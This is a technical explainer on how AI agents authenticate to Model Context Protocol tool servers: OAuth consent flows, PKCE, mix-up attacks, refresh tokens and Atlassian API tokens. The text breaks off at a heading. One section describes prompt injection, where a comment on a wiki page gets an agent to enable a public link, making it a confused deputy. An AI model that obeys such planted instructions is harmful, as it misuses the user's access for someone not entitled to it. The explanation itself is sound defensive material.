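# Authentication for AI agent tool servers: consent flows, API tokens and control of individual tool calls

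## What happens when an agent calls a tool server?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions. Many of those actions take place in other software, which the agent reaches through a tool server, a program that offers operations on a service, such as editing a page or querying a database. Because these operations can expose or change private data, the server's operator normally requires a credential. Usually, either a person signs in through a browser and approves the agent's access on a consent screen, or someone creates an API token beforehand and puts it in the agent's configuration, in which case no consent screen appears. Both methods determine whether the agent may connect. Further controls may be needed to check each tool call and decide whether the agent should carry it out.

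Most agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that dates from late 2024. In July 2026, its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though that is a poor guide to the number of servers in use. Earlier versions of the protocol required the client and server to open a session first. Under a revision introduced in the same announcement, each request carries everything the server needs to process it.

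### A small task and the programs involved

Suppose an employee notices that a paragraph of a Confluence page gives the wrong date for a maintenance window, and asks an agent to correct it. The employee wants the rest of the page left alone. Confluence is a wiki made by the software company Atlassian, which also runs a tool server for it called the Rovo MCP Server. According to Atlassian (2026), agents can use this cloud service to read, create and update work in Confluence, the issue tracker Jira and several other products.

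The employee types the request into an application that MCP's documentation calls the host, such as Claude Desktop or the editor Visual Studio Code. The host runs the conversation with the language model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it also enforces security policies and handles the user's consent. The host creates a separate MCP client for each tool server, a component that communicates only with that server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code connects to a server run by the error-tracking company Sentry and to another for local files, so it creates two clients.

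This arrangement keeps the conversation on the host's side. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. Atlassian's server therefore receives the agent's proposed edit, but not the sentence in which the employee asked for it, unless the agent copies that sentence into the call.

### From the request to the call

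The model can propose a call only if it knows which tools exist. The client asks for them with a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, a description and a schema of expected arguments for each tool. Trimmed to the essentials, the exchange looks like this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
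    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "getConfluenceContent",
        "description": "Read Confluence content",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "pageId": { "type": "string" } }
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "updateConfluenceContent",
        "description": "Update a Confluence document",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
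          "properties": {
            "pageId": { "type": "string" },
            "find": { "type": "string" },
            "replace": { "type": "string" }
          }
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Both tool names come from Atlassian's *Supported tools* (2026), but the arguments here and in the later call are illustrative. Atlassian's full catalogue is much longer, but the server at first sends only a set of primary tools, which includes the two needed for the date correction. An agent finds the others by giving a plain-language description of the job to a tool named `discover`. It then runs them through `executeRead`, `executeWrite` or `executeDestructive`, depending on the operation's risk.

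The host combines the tool lists from all its connected servers and gives the result to the model along with the employee's request. The model first proposes `getConfluenceContent` to get the page's text. Once the host has returned the text, the model works out the correction and proposes `updateConfluenceContent`. Each proposal contains only a tool name and arguments. The host intercepts it, picks the client connected to the right server, and has that client send the call.

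The host can also pause at this point and ask the employee. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. Application developers do not have to follow these recommendations, and the protocol prescribes no particular interface for them.

The call itself is an HTTP POST request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
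Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: updateConfluenceContent

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "updateConfluenceContent",
    "arguments": {
      "pageId": "48213",
      "find": "Maintenance begins on 12 May.",
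      "replace": "Maintenance begins on 19 May."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "writing-agent",
        "version": "2.3"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

If all goes well, the server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
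    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Page updated." }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The request includes the method and the tool name in both the headers and the body. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a gateway between client and server can use the headers to route or inspect the call without parsing the body, and the server must reject the request if the two copies don't match. The `_meta` block holds the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name. The client supplies this name itself, for the stated purpose of debugging and compatibility. The credential is sent separately, in the `Authorization` header.

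The contents of the arguments depend on how the developer built the tool. A feature request on Atlassian's issue tracker, *Support partial/targeted page updates (node-level edits) to avoid full-page rewrites*, describes an update tool that required the entire page body for every change. With such a tool, the employee's correction to one date reaches the server as a complete new page, and anyone who wants to see what changed must compare it with the old one. Atlassian's current list of tools mentions granular edits as well as replacement.

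### Local and remote servers

A tool server can run on the employee's computer or somewhere else, and this affects where the credential comes from and which program checks it. The client starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams, one of the two standard transports in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches works this way. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* explains that the two programs do not authenticate each other, because one started the other. A local server for Confluence would still need a credential to access Confluence. It would read the credential from its environment, for instance from a variable in which the employee has stored an API key, and Confluence's interface would check it.

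A remote server, such as Atlassian's Rovo server, accepts requests over HTTP, typically from many clients, so it cannot tell who is calling from how the connection began. It usually relies on the credential in the request. The client may have obtained that credential through OAuth, the standard behind consent screens, or it may send an API token from its configuration file. Atlassian allows API tokens only with an administrator's approval, according to *Authentication and authorization* (2026). The protocol makes authorisation optional, even over HTTP. Stack Overflow gives the example of context7, a remote server that offers read-only documentation without asking for a credential.

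Sources define "local" and "remote" servers differently. Stack Overflow counts every server that uses the HTTP transport as remote, even one on the user's own machine, whereas Model Context Protocol bases the label on where the program runs. A configuration on Atlassian Community combines the two arrangements. The client launches a small local program, `mcp-remote`, and gives it an `Authorization` header for Atlassian's remote server. The secret is therefore stored in a local configuration file but checked by a server in Atlassian's cloud.

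### Checking the credential

When the request to change the date arrives, the remote server performs *authentication*, which means establishing whose credential it has received. For example, it finds that the token is valid and belongs to the employee's Atlassian account. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* also requires a server to confirm that an access token was meant for it and not for another service, and to answer an invalid or expired token with HTTP status code 401.

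The token is a *bearer credential*, which means it works for anyone who holds it. If an intruder copies the employee's token out of a log file, the server will accept the intruder's requests just as it accepts the agent's. Stack Overflow compares a bearer token to a car key and recommends a short lifetime, so that a stolen token soon stops working.

*Authorisation* is the decision about what an authenticated party may do. For example, the server might recognise the employee's token but refuse the edit because the employee has no right to change that page. The decision depends partly on *scope*, a named class of permissions attached to a token. To call `updateConfluenceContent`, the agent needs a token with the scope `write:confluence:agent-interface`; the corresponding read scope is not enough. If the token lacks the required scope, a server that follows MCP's recommendation returns status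 code 403 and names the scopes that the operation requires.

The client must send its access token with every HTTP request, so it sends the same token when it edits the page as when it read it. The protocol keeps no session between calls, but some servers need to link them, as when a shopping tool creates a basket and later adds items to it. Such a server can return an identifier for the basket, which the model passes back as an argument. On an authenticated server, the identifier does not itself grant access to the basket, and the Model Context Protocol guidance is that the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

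After these checks, the service can act. According to Atlassian's *Configuring OAuth 2.1* (2026), the server validates the token, adds context about the user and the product, and forwards the request. Atlassian also states that an agent's actions respect the user's existing permissions, so an employee who cannot edit the page in a browser should not be able to edit it through the agent. If the edit goes through, Confluence stores the new version, the server returns the result to the client, and the host passes it to the model, which may report back to the employee or propose another call.

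Tool servers often call a service that another organisation runs. The server needs its own credential for that call, because MCP forbids it to pass along the client's token. One way to keep the original caller visible is token exchange, in which an authorization server takes the client's token and issues a new one that identifies the client, the tool server and the target service. This supports *delegation*, in which the agent acts for the user and both remain identifiable. The page history in Confluence might then attribute the corrected date to "writing agent, on behalf of" the employee. If the agent had used the employee's own credential and the history showed only the employee's name, that would be impersonation.

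### When the instructions come from the page

The agent must read the page before correcting it, and the page may include text written by other people. *Prompt injection* is text in such material that the model follows as an instruction. Suppose someone comments under the maintenance notice that AI assistants should turn on the page's public link, and the model does so after fixing the date. Atlassian's server has a tool for enabling public links, so the request would look like any other call.

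If the person who wrote that comment had no right to publish the page, the agent has become a *confused deputy*, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone not entitled to it. The commenter could not have enabled the link, but the agent could because it had the employee's token. No one stole a credential. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance applies the same term to attacks on MCP proxy servers, which are tool servers that connect onward to other services, so the deputy need not be a language model.

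### Three questions about one call

The call that changes the date raises three questions, and a system can settle one of them while leaving the others open.

The party behind a tool call could be the employee, the agent, the company that makes the host application, or an intruder with a copied token, among others. A valid token has to identify somebody, but how many of these parties it can be used to distinguish depends on how the agent obtained it and what the server records.

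That identity's permissions depend on the token's scopes, the tools an administrator has enabled, and the employee's own rights in Confluence. These are fairly stable, and an administrator can set most of them before the agent makes its first call.

The employee asked the agent to correct one date on one page. With the same token and the same permitted tool, the agent could submit the right correction, a rewrite of the whole page, or a change suggested in a stranger's comment. To decide whether a particular call should go ahead, someone or something has to check its arguments, and probably also the employee's request, which the server never received.

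## How does a consent flow give an agent access?

OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The person signs in and approves the request on a page that the application does not control, and the application then receives an access token. In MCP, the application is the MCP client, and the tool server accepts the token. The authorization server, which signs the user in and issues the token, may belong to the same organisation as the tool server or to a different one.

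The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 builds its flow on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. In the messages below, `mcp.example.com` is the wiki's tool server and `auth.example.com` is its authorization server. The hostnames and scope names are invented, and the line breaks in long requests are for display only.

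### From a refused request to the authorization server

The employee adds the wiki to the agent, and the client asks for the list of tools without sending a token. The server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  scope="pages:read pages:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The header gives the scopes that the client should request and the address of a document called the *protected resource metadata*. The client fetches that document:

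```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["pages:read", "pages:write"]
}
```

If the header contains no address, the client tries two standard locations, first one that includes the server's path and then one at the root of the domain. If the document lists several authorization servers, the client chooses one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to keep separate registrations and tokens for each authorization server.

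The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on the protocol, argues that this document keeps the agent from guessing where to ask for permission or being tricked into asking in the wrong place. That holds if the tool server is honest, but a malicious server writes its own metadata and can list any authorization server, including someone else's. Several of the later checks exist for this reason.

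The client next needs the authorization server's endpoints. It requests `https://auth.example.com/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` and, if that fails, the equivalent address under OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. The reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://auth.example.com",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://auth.example.com/token",
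  "response_types_supported": ["code"],
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

The `issuer` is the authorization server's identifier. The client must discard the document if the `issuer` is not identical to the identifier it used to build the document's address. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a document at `attacker.example` that claims to describe `honest.example`, and the client might accept it.

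### Three ways to register a client

The client needs a client ID before it can request access. The authorization server uses the ID to look up the client's name, which it shows on the consent screen, and the client's *redirect URIs*, the addresses where the server may send the result.

With *pre-registration*, a developer or user enters these details at the authorization server by hand and gets an ID in return. This suits a company that connects its own agent to its own services. It fails when the two sides have never dealt with each other. Examples from slides presented at the IETF include an open-source chat application that connects to a self-hosted server and an MCP client that lets its user connect to any tool server.

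With *Dynamic Client Registration*, a client registers itself by posting its name and redirect URIs to a registration endpoint. The authorization server stores them and returns a new client ID. No one has to approve the registration unless the operator adds a policy that requires approval.

A *Client ID Metadata Document* removes the registration request altogether. The application's developer publishes a small file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID:

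```json
{
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "client_name": "Writing Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

When the authorization server receives a client ID that is a web address, it fetches the file at that address. It then checks that the `client_id` in the file matches the address exactly and that the file lists the redirect URI from the client's request.

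| | Pre-registration | Client ID Metadata Document | Dynamic Client Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the client ID | A manual entry at the authorization server | The address of a file that the developer publishes | The authorization server, on the client's request |
| Record at the authorization server | One for each application | A temporary copy of the file | One for each registration |
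| Basis for trusting the client's name | The person or company that registered it | Control of the web domain | The client's own claim |
| If the tool server moves to another authorization server | Someone must register the client again | The same ID still works | The client must register again |
| Status in July 2026 | First choice if the client already has an ID | Preferred for clients and servers with no prior relationship | Deprecated, kept as a fallback |

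Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets the order of preference in the last row, and adds that if none of the three options is available, the client should ask the user to enter the details.

One argument for metadata documents over dynamic registration is that they are easier to administer. Auth0's *Client ID Metadata Documents Are the Future of MCP Client Registration* (2025) describes dynamic registration as stateful, complex and expensive to operate. Auth0 sells identity software and has an interest in the matter, but the criticism follows from the design. When many clients connect to many servers, each authorization server collects records of applications it knows nothing about. The proposal that brought metadata documents into MCP also argues, as Model Context Protocol describes it, that an authorization server can decide whether to trust an unfamiliar client based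 on the domain that hosts its metadata document. An operator might accept any client with an HTTPS address, or only those on a list of approved domains.

For applications that run on the user's own computer, the domain is weaker evidence of the client's identity. The redirect URI in the example, `127.0.0.1`, means "this machine", and any program on the machine could listen there. A malicious program could therefore send the writing agent's public client ID, and the consent screen would show the writing agent's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. The authorization server must display the hostname of the redirect URI and should add a warning when a client redirects only to the local machine, but a user may not understand either. A client can also authenticate with a private key, but this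 helps a downloadable application less than one on a company's own servers, because anyone who downloads the application could extract the key.

The July revision deprecated dynamic registration but kept it in the specification because some authorization servers do not yet support metadata documents. The maintainers' new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so the method will remain until at least late July 2027.

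### Approval in the browser

The client now opens the employee's browser at the authorization endpoint:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fapp.example.com%2Foauth%2Fclient-metadata.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=pages%3Aread%20pages%3Awrite
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
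  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=q81LmZ HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
```

The employee signs in, sees a page with the client's name, and approves. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client with an *authorization code*, a temporary value that the client can exchange for a token:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback?code=AUTH_CODE
  &state=q81LmZ&iss=https%3A%2F%2Fauth.example.com
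```

The authorization server must check that the redirect URI exactly matches a registered one. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the request so that the browser sends the employee to a phishing site. The client should discard any response whose `state` value doesn't match the one it sent.

A tool server that acts as a proxy for another company's service may use a single client ID with that company for all the clients behind it. If the company skips its consent screen because the employee has already approved the proxy, an attacker who has registered a client with the proxy could receive a code without the employee's agreement. The specification therefore requires the proxy to get the user's consent separately for each dynamically registered client before sending the user to the other company.

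### Checking which server issued the response

The last parameter in the redirect, `iss`, identifies the authorization server that issued the response. It guards against a *mix-up attack*, in which the client sends a code issued by a legitimate authorization server to an attacker's server.

Suppose the employee connects a second tool, and an attacker runs its authorization server. The client opens the browser at the attacker's address, which redirects to the wiki's authorization server. The employee, who may already be signed in there, approves a familiar-looking request, and the wiki's server returns a genuine code to the client. Because the client has the attacker's server on record for this flow, it sends the code there, and the attacker uses it to get a token for the wiki.

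To prevent this, the client must store the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compare it with `iss` before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the stored value is the attacker's and the returned value is the wiki's, so the client stops. Model Context Protocol requires the two strings to match exactly, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference.

Under the July revision, authorization servers should send `iss`, but they do not have to. If a server's metadata indicates that it sends `iss` and the response lacks it, the client must reject the response. If the metadata does not indicate this and the response lacks `iss`, the client proceeds without this defence. In its announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that mix-up attacks are more common in MCP deployments, where a single client deals with many servers, and says that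 in a later version, clients will be expected to reject responses without `iss`.

### Exchanging the code, and what PKCE prevents

The authorization code passes through the browser and the operating system, where another program may be able to read it. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, describe a malicious phone app that registers to receive the same kind of redirect as the legitimate app, intercepts the code and exchanges it for a token. They report that attackers had already used this method. A password built into the legitimate app would not stop them, because every copy contains the same password and an attacker can extract it.

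Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), replaces that password with a new secret for every flow. The client keeps the secret, called the *verifier*, and sends only a value derived from it, the *challenge*, when it opens the browser. The standard, also known as RFC 7636, works through a pair of these values. The client first generates 32 random bytes, beginning 116, 24, 223. It encodes them in base64url, which turns every three bytes into four characters that are safe in a web address. The first three bytes become `dBjf`, and all 32 give a verifier of 43 characters:

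```text
dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
```

The client then runs the text of the verifier through SHA-256, a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The result is another 32 bytes, beginning 19, 211, 30, and the same encoding turns them into the challenge that appeared in the authorization request above:

```text
E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

The authorization server stores this challenge with the code. When the client exchanges the code, it sends the verifier directly to the token endpoint over an encrypted connection:

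```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=AUTH_CODE
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fapp.example.com%2Foauth%2Fclient-metadata.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
```

The server hashes and encodes the verifier in the same way and compares the result with the stored challenge. If they match, it issues the token. A program that has intercepted the code cannot produce the verifier, even if it also has the challenge, because it would have to reverse SHA-256 or guess a random 256-bit number.

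The standard also defines a method called `plain`, in which the challenge and the verifier are the same string, so anyone who reads the first request has the secret. MCP clients must use the hashed method, `S256`, whenever they technically can. They must also refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata lists no PKCE methods.

PKCE proves that the program exchanging the code is the one that started the flow, but not that this program is the writing agent. A malicious program can start its own flow with its own verifier, and the main obstacle is then the employee's approval. PKCE also does not help in the mix-up attack, because the client sends the attacker the verifier along with the code.

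### A token for one server

If all is in order, the authorization server replies:

```json
{
  "access_token": "ACCESS_TOKEN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "REFRESH_TOKEN",
  "scope": "pages:read pages:write"
}
```

The client can now repeat the request that the server refused at the start:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
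MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/list
```

The body is the same as before. (The specification's own illustration of this header still shows a GET request, although the July revision removed the GET endpoint.)

Both the authorization request and the token request included a `resource` parameter with the tool server's address. The authorization server can write that address into the token as its *audience*, and the tool server checks it when the token arrives.

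These two steps limit what a malicious tool server can do with a token. Suppose the employee connects the agent to a recipe server whose metadata falsely lists the wiki's authorization server. The client follows the listing, the employee approves, and the client sends the resulting token to the recipe server. The wiki rejects this token because its audience is the recipe server's address. Without an audience, the recipe server's operator could use the token to read the wiki. A well-configured authorization server might not issue the token at all, since there is no reason for the recipe server to be registered with it.

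The protection depends on the authorization server supporting the parameter. MCP clients must send it either way, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue tokens with a general audience or none. The tool server must then verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, and the specification does not define a method.

### When the employee has gone

The access token in the example expires after 3,600 seconds. MCP recommends short lifetimes but sets no maximum.

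A short lifetime would be a nuisance if the employee had to approve the agent again every hour, so the authorization server may also issue a *refresh token*. The client keeps it and sends it only to the authorization server, to get a new access token:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=REFRESH_TOKEN
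&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fapp.example.com%2Foauth%2Fclient-metadata.json
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.example.com%2Fmcp
```

This exchange doesn't need a browser or a person. An agent that an employee approves on Monday can edit a page on Thursday night while the employee is asleep, using an access token that did not exist when the employee signed in. If each refresh also renews the refresh token's lifetime, access can continue indefinitely.

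A client that needs refresh tokens should include `refresh_token` among the grant types in its metadata, as the writing agent does. If the authorization server lists a scope called `offline_access`, the client may request that too. The server still decides whether to issue a refresh token.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that long-running access has existed in company systems for many years. He expects agents to make it more common because they can work across several systems and continue long after the user first interacts with them. He regards refresh tokens as a tool for both usability and security in such work. Refresh tokens allow access tokens to be short-lived, but they also mean that the employee doesn't have to approve the agent again when an access token expires.

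A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it can be used repeatedly to get new access tokens. The authorization server must therefore *rotate* refresh tokens for *public clients*, which cannot keep a built-in secret and include most desktop applications. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the server returns a new one and retires the old one. If a thief and the real client both use the same token, the server rejects the second attempt and detects that the token was copied.

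*Revocation* ends access before the tokens expire. OAuth has a separate standard for it, and Archestra's *MCP OAuth 2.1 Quick Reference*, a guide from a software vendor, lists a `/revoke` endpoint that a client can call when the user logs out or someone has compromised a token. MCP's authorisation rules cover expiry and rotation but don't add a revocation step. If an employee only deletes the agent from a laptop, its access may remain, and a copied refresh token would still work. The agent may also keep its access after the employee leaves the company. It loses access when the authorization server stops accepting the refresh token, which depends on how the company has connected that server to its staff accounts. Even then, a tool server that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept the last access token until its one-hour lifetime ends.

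### How the specification reached this point

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records that the revision of 26 March 2025 added one. That revision already required PKCE for all clients. Its main example treated the tool server as its own authorization server, although the two could be separate. A client that found no metadata removed the path from the tool server's address and tried `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on the same domain. The revision also strongly recommended dynamic registration, because clients could not know all possible servers in advance.

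Having the tool server act as the authorization server was awkward for a company that already had a sign-in service. The tool server had to send users to that service to sign in, then keep track of which of its own tokens matched which of the service's tokens. The revision of 18 June 2025 separated the two roles. Tool servers became OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens, and clients used protected resource metadata to find out where to get them. The revision also required clients to use the `resource` parameter, with the stated aim of preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

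The revision of 25 November 2025 made it easier to fit the flow to existing systems. It added discovery through OpenID Connect and no longer required tool servers to announce their metadata in a header of the 401 response. Model Context Protocol describes the second change as a correction, since the underlying OAuth standard had always treated that header as optional. The revision also added metadata documents as the recommended form of registration and changed dynamic registration from recommended to optional.

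Most of the July 2026 changes tighten or clarify existing rules. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the check on `iss`, the deprecation of dynamic registration, and a rule that a client must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. A client that still registers dynamically must now specify whether it is a web or a native application, because some authorization servers defaulted to "web" and then rejected desktop programs for redirecting to the local machine. The revision also explains how to request refresh tokens and how to keep existing scopes when requesting more. Tabata points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth, and that MCP adds an explanation of how they apply when one client deals with many servers.

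Authorisation has stayed optional in all four revisions of the Model Context Protocol. Even for implementations that support authorisation over HTTP, the protocol recommends this flow but does not require it.

### What the employee has approved

When the flow is complete, the authorization server has linked the client that requested access, the user who signed in, the tool server the token is for, and the scopes the token carries. Some of these links are more reliable than others. The user has authenticated, but the client's identity may rest on a public address that another program on the same machine could copy, and the token can be tied to one tool server only if the authorization server supports audiences.

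The authorization request has no parameter for the task, which here is correcting one date. It asks for the scopes `pages:read` and `pages:write`, and the token lets the agent attempt any operation that the server places under them. In this flow, the agent needs no new approval to rewrite a different page next week. If it needs another scope, the client can send the employee back to the browser to approve it.

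## How does an agent connect without a consent screen?

The consent flow needs an employee at a browser when the agent first connects, but many agents run with no employee or browser available. A company might schedule an agent to check every maintenance notice in Confluence at three in the morning, or have one update a page whenever a build pipeline releases new software. An agent may also start other agents that nobody is watching.

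An employee could approve such a job once and leave it with a refresh token. This is awkward in a build pipeline, which often starts each run on a clean machine. If the authorization server rotates refresh tokens, each run has to save the new one where the next run can find it. Two runs that start together may also send the same refresh token, and the server could treat the second request as a sign that the token was stolen.

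### Atlassian adds API tokens

Atlassian's Rovo server at first offered no way to connect agents that couldn't log in through a browser. In *How to use Atlassian Rovo MCP Server in headless environments*, a post on the company's user forum, Govindaraj (2025) asked how to connect agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. The server required a browser login, and the job had no browser. In December 2025, another forum member replied that no supported method existed and suggested leaving the MCP server out of the pipeline and calling Atlassian's ordinary web APIs directly.

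By late February 2026, Atlassian had announced that the server would also accept API tokens, for uses such as pipelines, scheduled jobs and backend services. It still recommended OAuth when a user is there to approve access.

Atlassian leaves API token authentication off by default because its OAuth allowlists don't cover agents that connect this way. With OAuth, an administrator can list the domains to which the server may send a user after approval. A client with an API token never goes through that redirect, so the server has no address to compare with the list. A separate list of permitted IP addresses still applies.

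Another difference, described in Atlassian's *Configuring authentication via API token*, is that Atlassian ties OAuth access tokens, but not API tokens, to a particular *cloud ID*, which identifies one of a customer's sites. An agent using an API token must therefore supply the cloud ID as an argument to any tool that needs to know the site, and it might choose the wrong one if the token's owner can use two sites. In its announcement, Atlassian said it was exploring filters that would limit a token to chosen products and sites.

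An administrator who keeps API tokens disabled may lose some tools. In June 2026, Atlassian listed the tools for Jira Service Management and Bitbucket Cloud as available only with API tokens. By September, its API token guide listed code search and the Teams tools as available only with OAuth. A company that wants all the tools may therefore have to allow both methods, even if it considers one less secure.

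### What the client sends

A *personal API token* belongs to a user. Atlassian's instructions are to join the user's email address and the token with a colon, then encode the pair in Base64, a close relative of the encoding that PKCE uses. With an invented address and token, the result is:

```console
$ echo -n "ana@example.com:dummy-token" | base64
YW5hQGV4YW1wbGUuY29tOmR1bW15LXRva2Vu
```

The client sends this string with every request:

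```http
POST /v2/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.atlassian.com
Authorization: Basic YW5hQGV4YW1wbGUuY29tOmR1bW15LXRva2Vu
```

The string looks scrambled, but anyone who sees it can reverse the encoding:

```console
$ echo "YW5hQGV4YW1wbGUuY29tOmR1bW15LXRva2Vu" | base64 --decode
ana@example.com:dummy-token
```

Base64 has no key, so `ana` at the start of a string always becomes `YW5h`. HTTPS encrypts the header on its way to the server, but anyone who finds the encoded string in a log or configuration file can decode it to get the token.

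The `-n` in the first command is easy to forget. Without it, `echo` adds a line break, the encoded string ends in `Cg==`, and the server receives a token with an extra character. If an agent connects but finds only two tools, Atlassian gives incorrect encoding as the most likely cause.

A *service account key* belongs to an account that an administrator has created for a program. The client sends it without an email address and without encoding it:

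```http
Authorization: Bearer SERVICE_ACCOUNT_KEY
```

A client sends an OAuth access token in the same form of header as the key, although it may have received the token a minute ago and the key may be months old. The personal token is also a bearer credential, even though its header uses the word `Basic`.

### From creation to revocation

When an authorization server issues an access token, it can identify the client that requested it. A user creates an API token on a settings page, before any client is involved, and can paste it into any program, or into several.

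The owner often chooses the scopes and expiry date at this point. A token for correcting dates in Confluence needs only the scopes for reading and writing Confluence content. But in March 2026, a user commenting on Atlassian's announcement quoted a link from the company's setup instructions that opened the token page with the longest lifetime and all scopes already selected. An owner can change these settings, but may well leave them alone when in a hurry to get a job running.

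The client must then store the token. Atlassian recommends keeping service account keys in a secrets manager or the build system's protected storage. Storage on ordinary computers has been less secure. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025) that several MCP tools kept long-term API keys in plain text. On macOS, it found that the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let every user and program on the machine read it. Some people had typed keys into the chat, and the editors Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs with the same permissions. These applications may have changed since, but the routes to a stored key that Trail of Bits lists are still plausible: malware that searches the usual folders, a flaw in unrelated software that exposes files, another user of a shared computer, or a backup that copies the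 file to the cloud.

Trail of Bits also found that a community-made server for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that, on some systems, other users could change. Without needing to read the employee's token, an attacker could replace it with one for the attacker's own account. The employee would then save confidential designs to that account without noticing.

Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS, or OAuth where the service supports it. It suggests tighter file permissions only as a last resort. These keep out other users but do little against malware running under the employee's account.

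OAuth tokens and API tokens also tend to expire differently. Elastic's *OAuth for MCP clients* contrasts a static, long-lived API key with an OAuth connection, for which the client gets short-lived access tokens in the background. An OAuth connection to Elastic, a search software company, expires after 30 days without use. A job that runs every night never reaches that limit, so it keeps its access until someone revokes it. An API token with a fixed expiry date stops working on that date, however often the job uses it. OAuth access can therefore outlast an API token, even though each access token is valid only briefly.

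An OAuth client receives replacement tokens automatically. To rotate an API token, someone has to create a new one, put it everywhere the old one was used, and then revoke the old one. Until the old token is revoked, an attacker could steal either one, but revoking it before the nightly job has switched to the new token makes that job fail.

Revocation is simplest when each job has its own token. If six jobs share a token and an intruder copies it from one of them, revoking it stops all six. Elastic's OAuth connections are easier to separate because each user's approval creates a new connection. An administrator can revoke one employee's connection and leave the others running, or revoke the client and cut off everyone who uses it.

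If nobody notices that a token has been stolen, the thief can use it from another computer until it expires, without a browser, a client ID or a PKCE verifier. The token's scopes and its owner's permissions limit the damage. A list of permitted IP addresses could block the thief, though it is harder to maintain for a build service whose machines change address.

Only some of these weaknesses apply to every API token. Every API token exists before the client connects, works for whoever holds it, and can move from one program to another without the server detecting it. Scopes, expiry dates and IP restrictions vary by service. Atlassian's tokens, for example, have scopes and can expire, so they don't necessarily give permanent access to the whole account. An authorization server can also issue OAuth access tokens with broad scopes and long lifetimes.

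### OAuth for a program with no user

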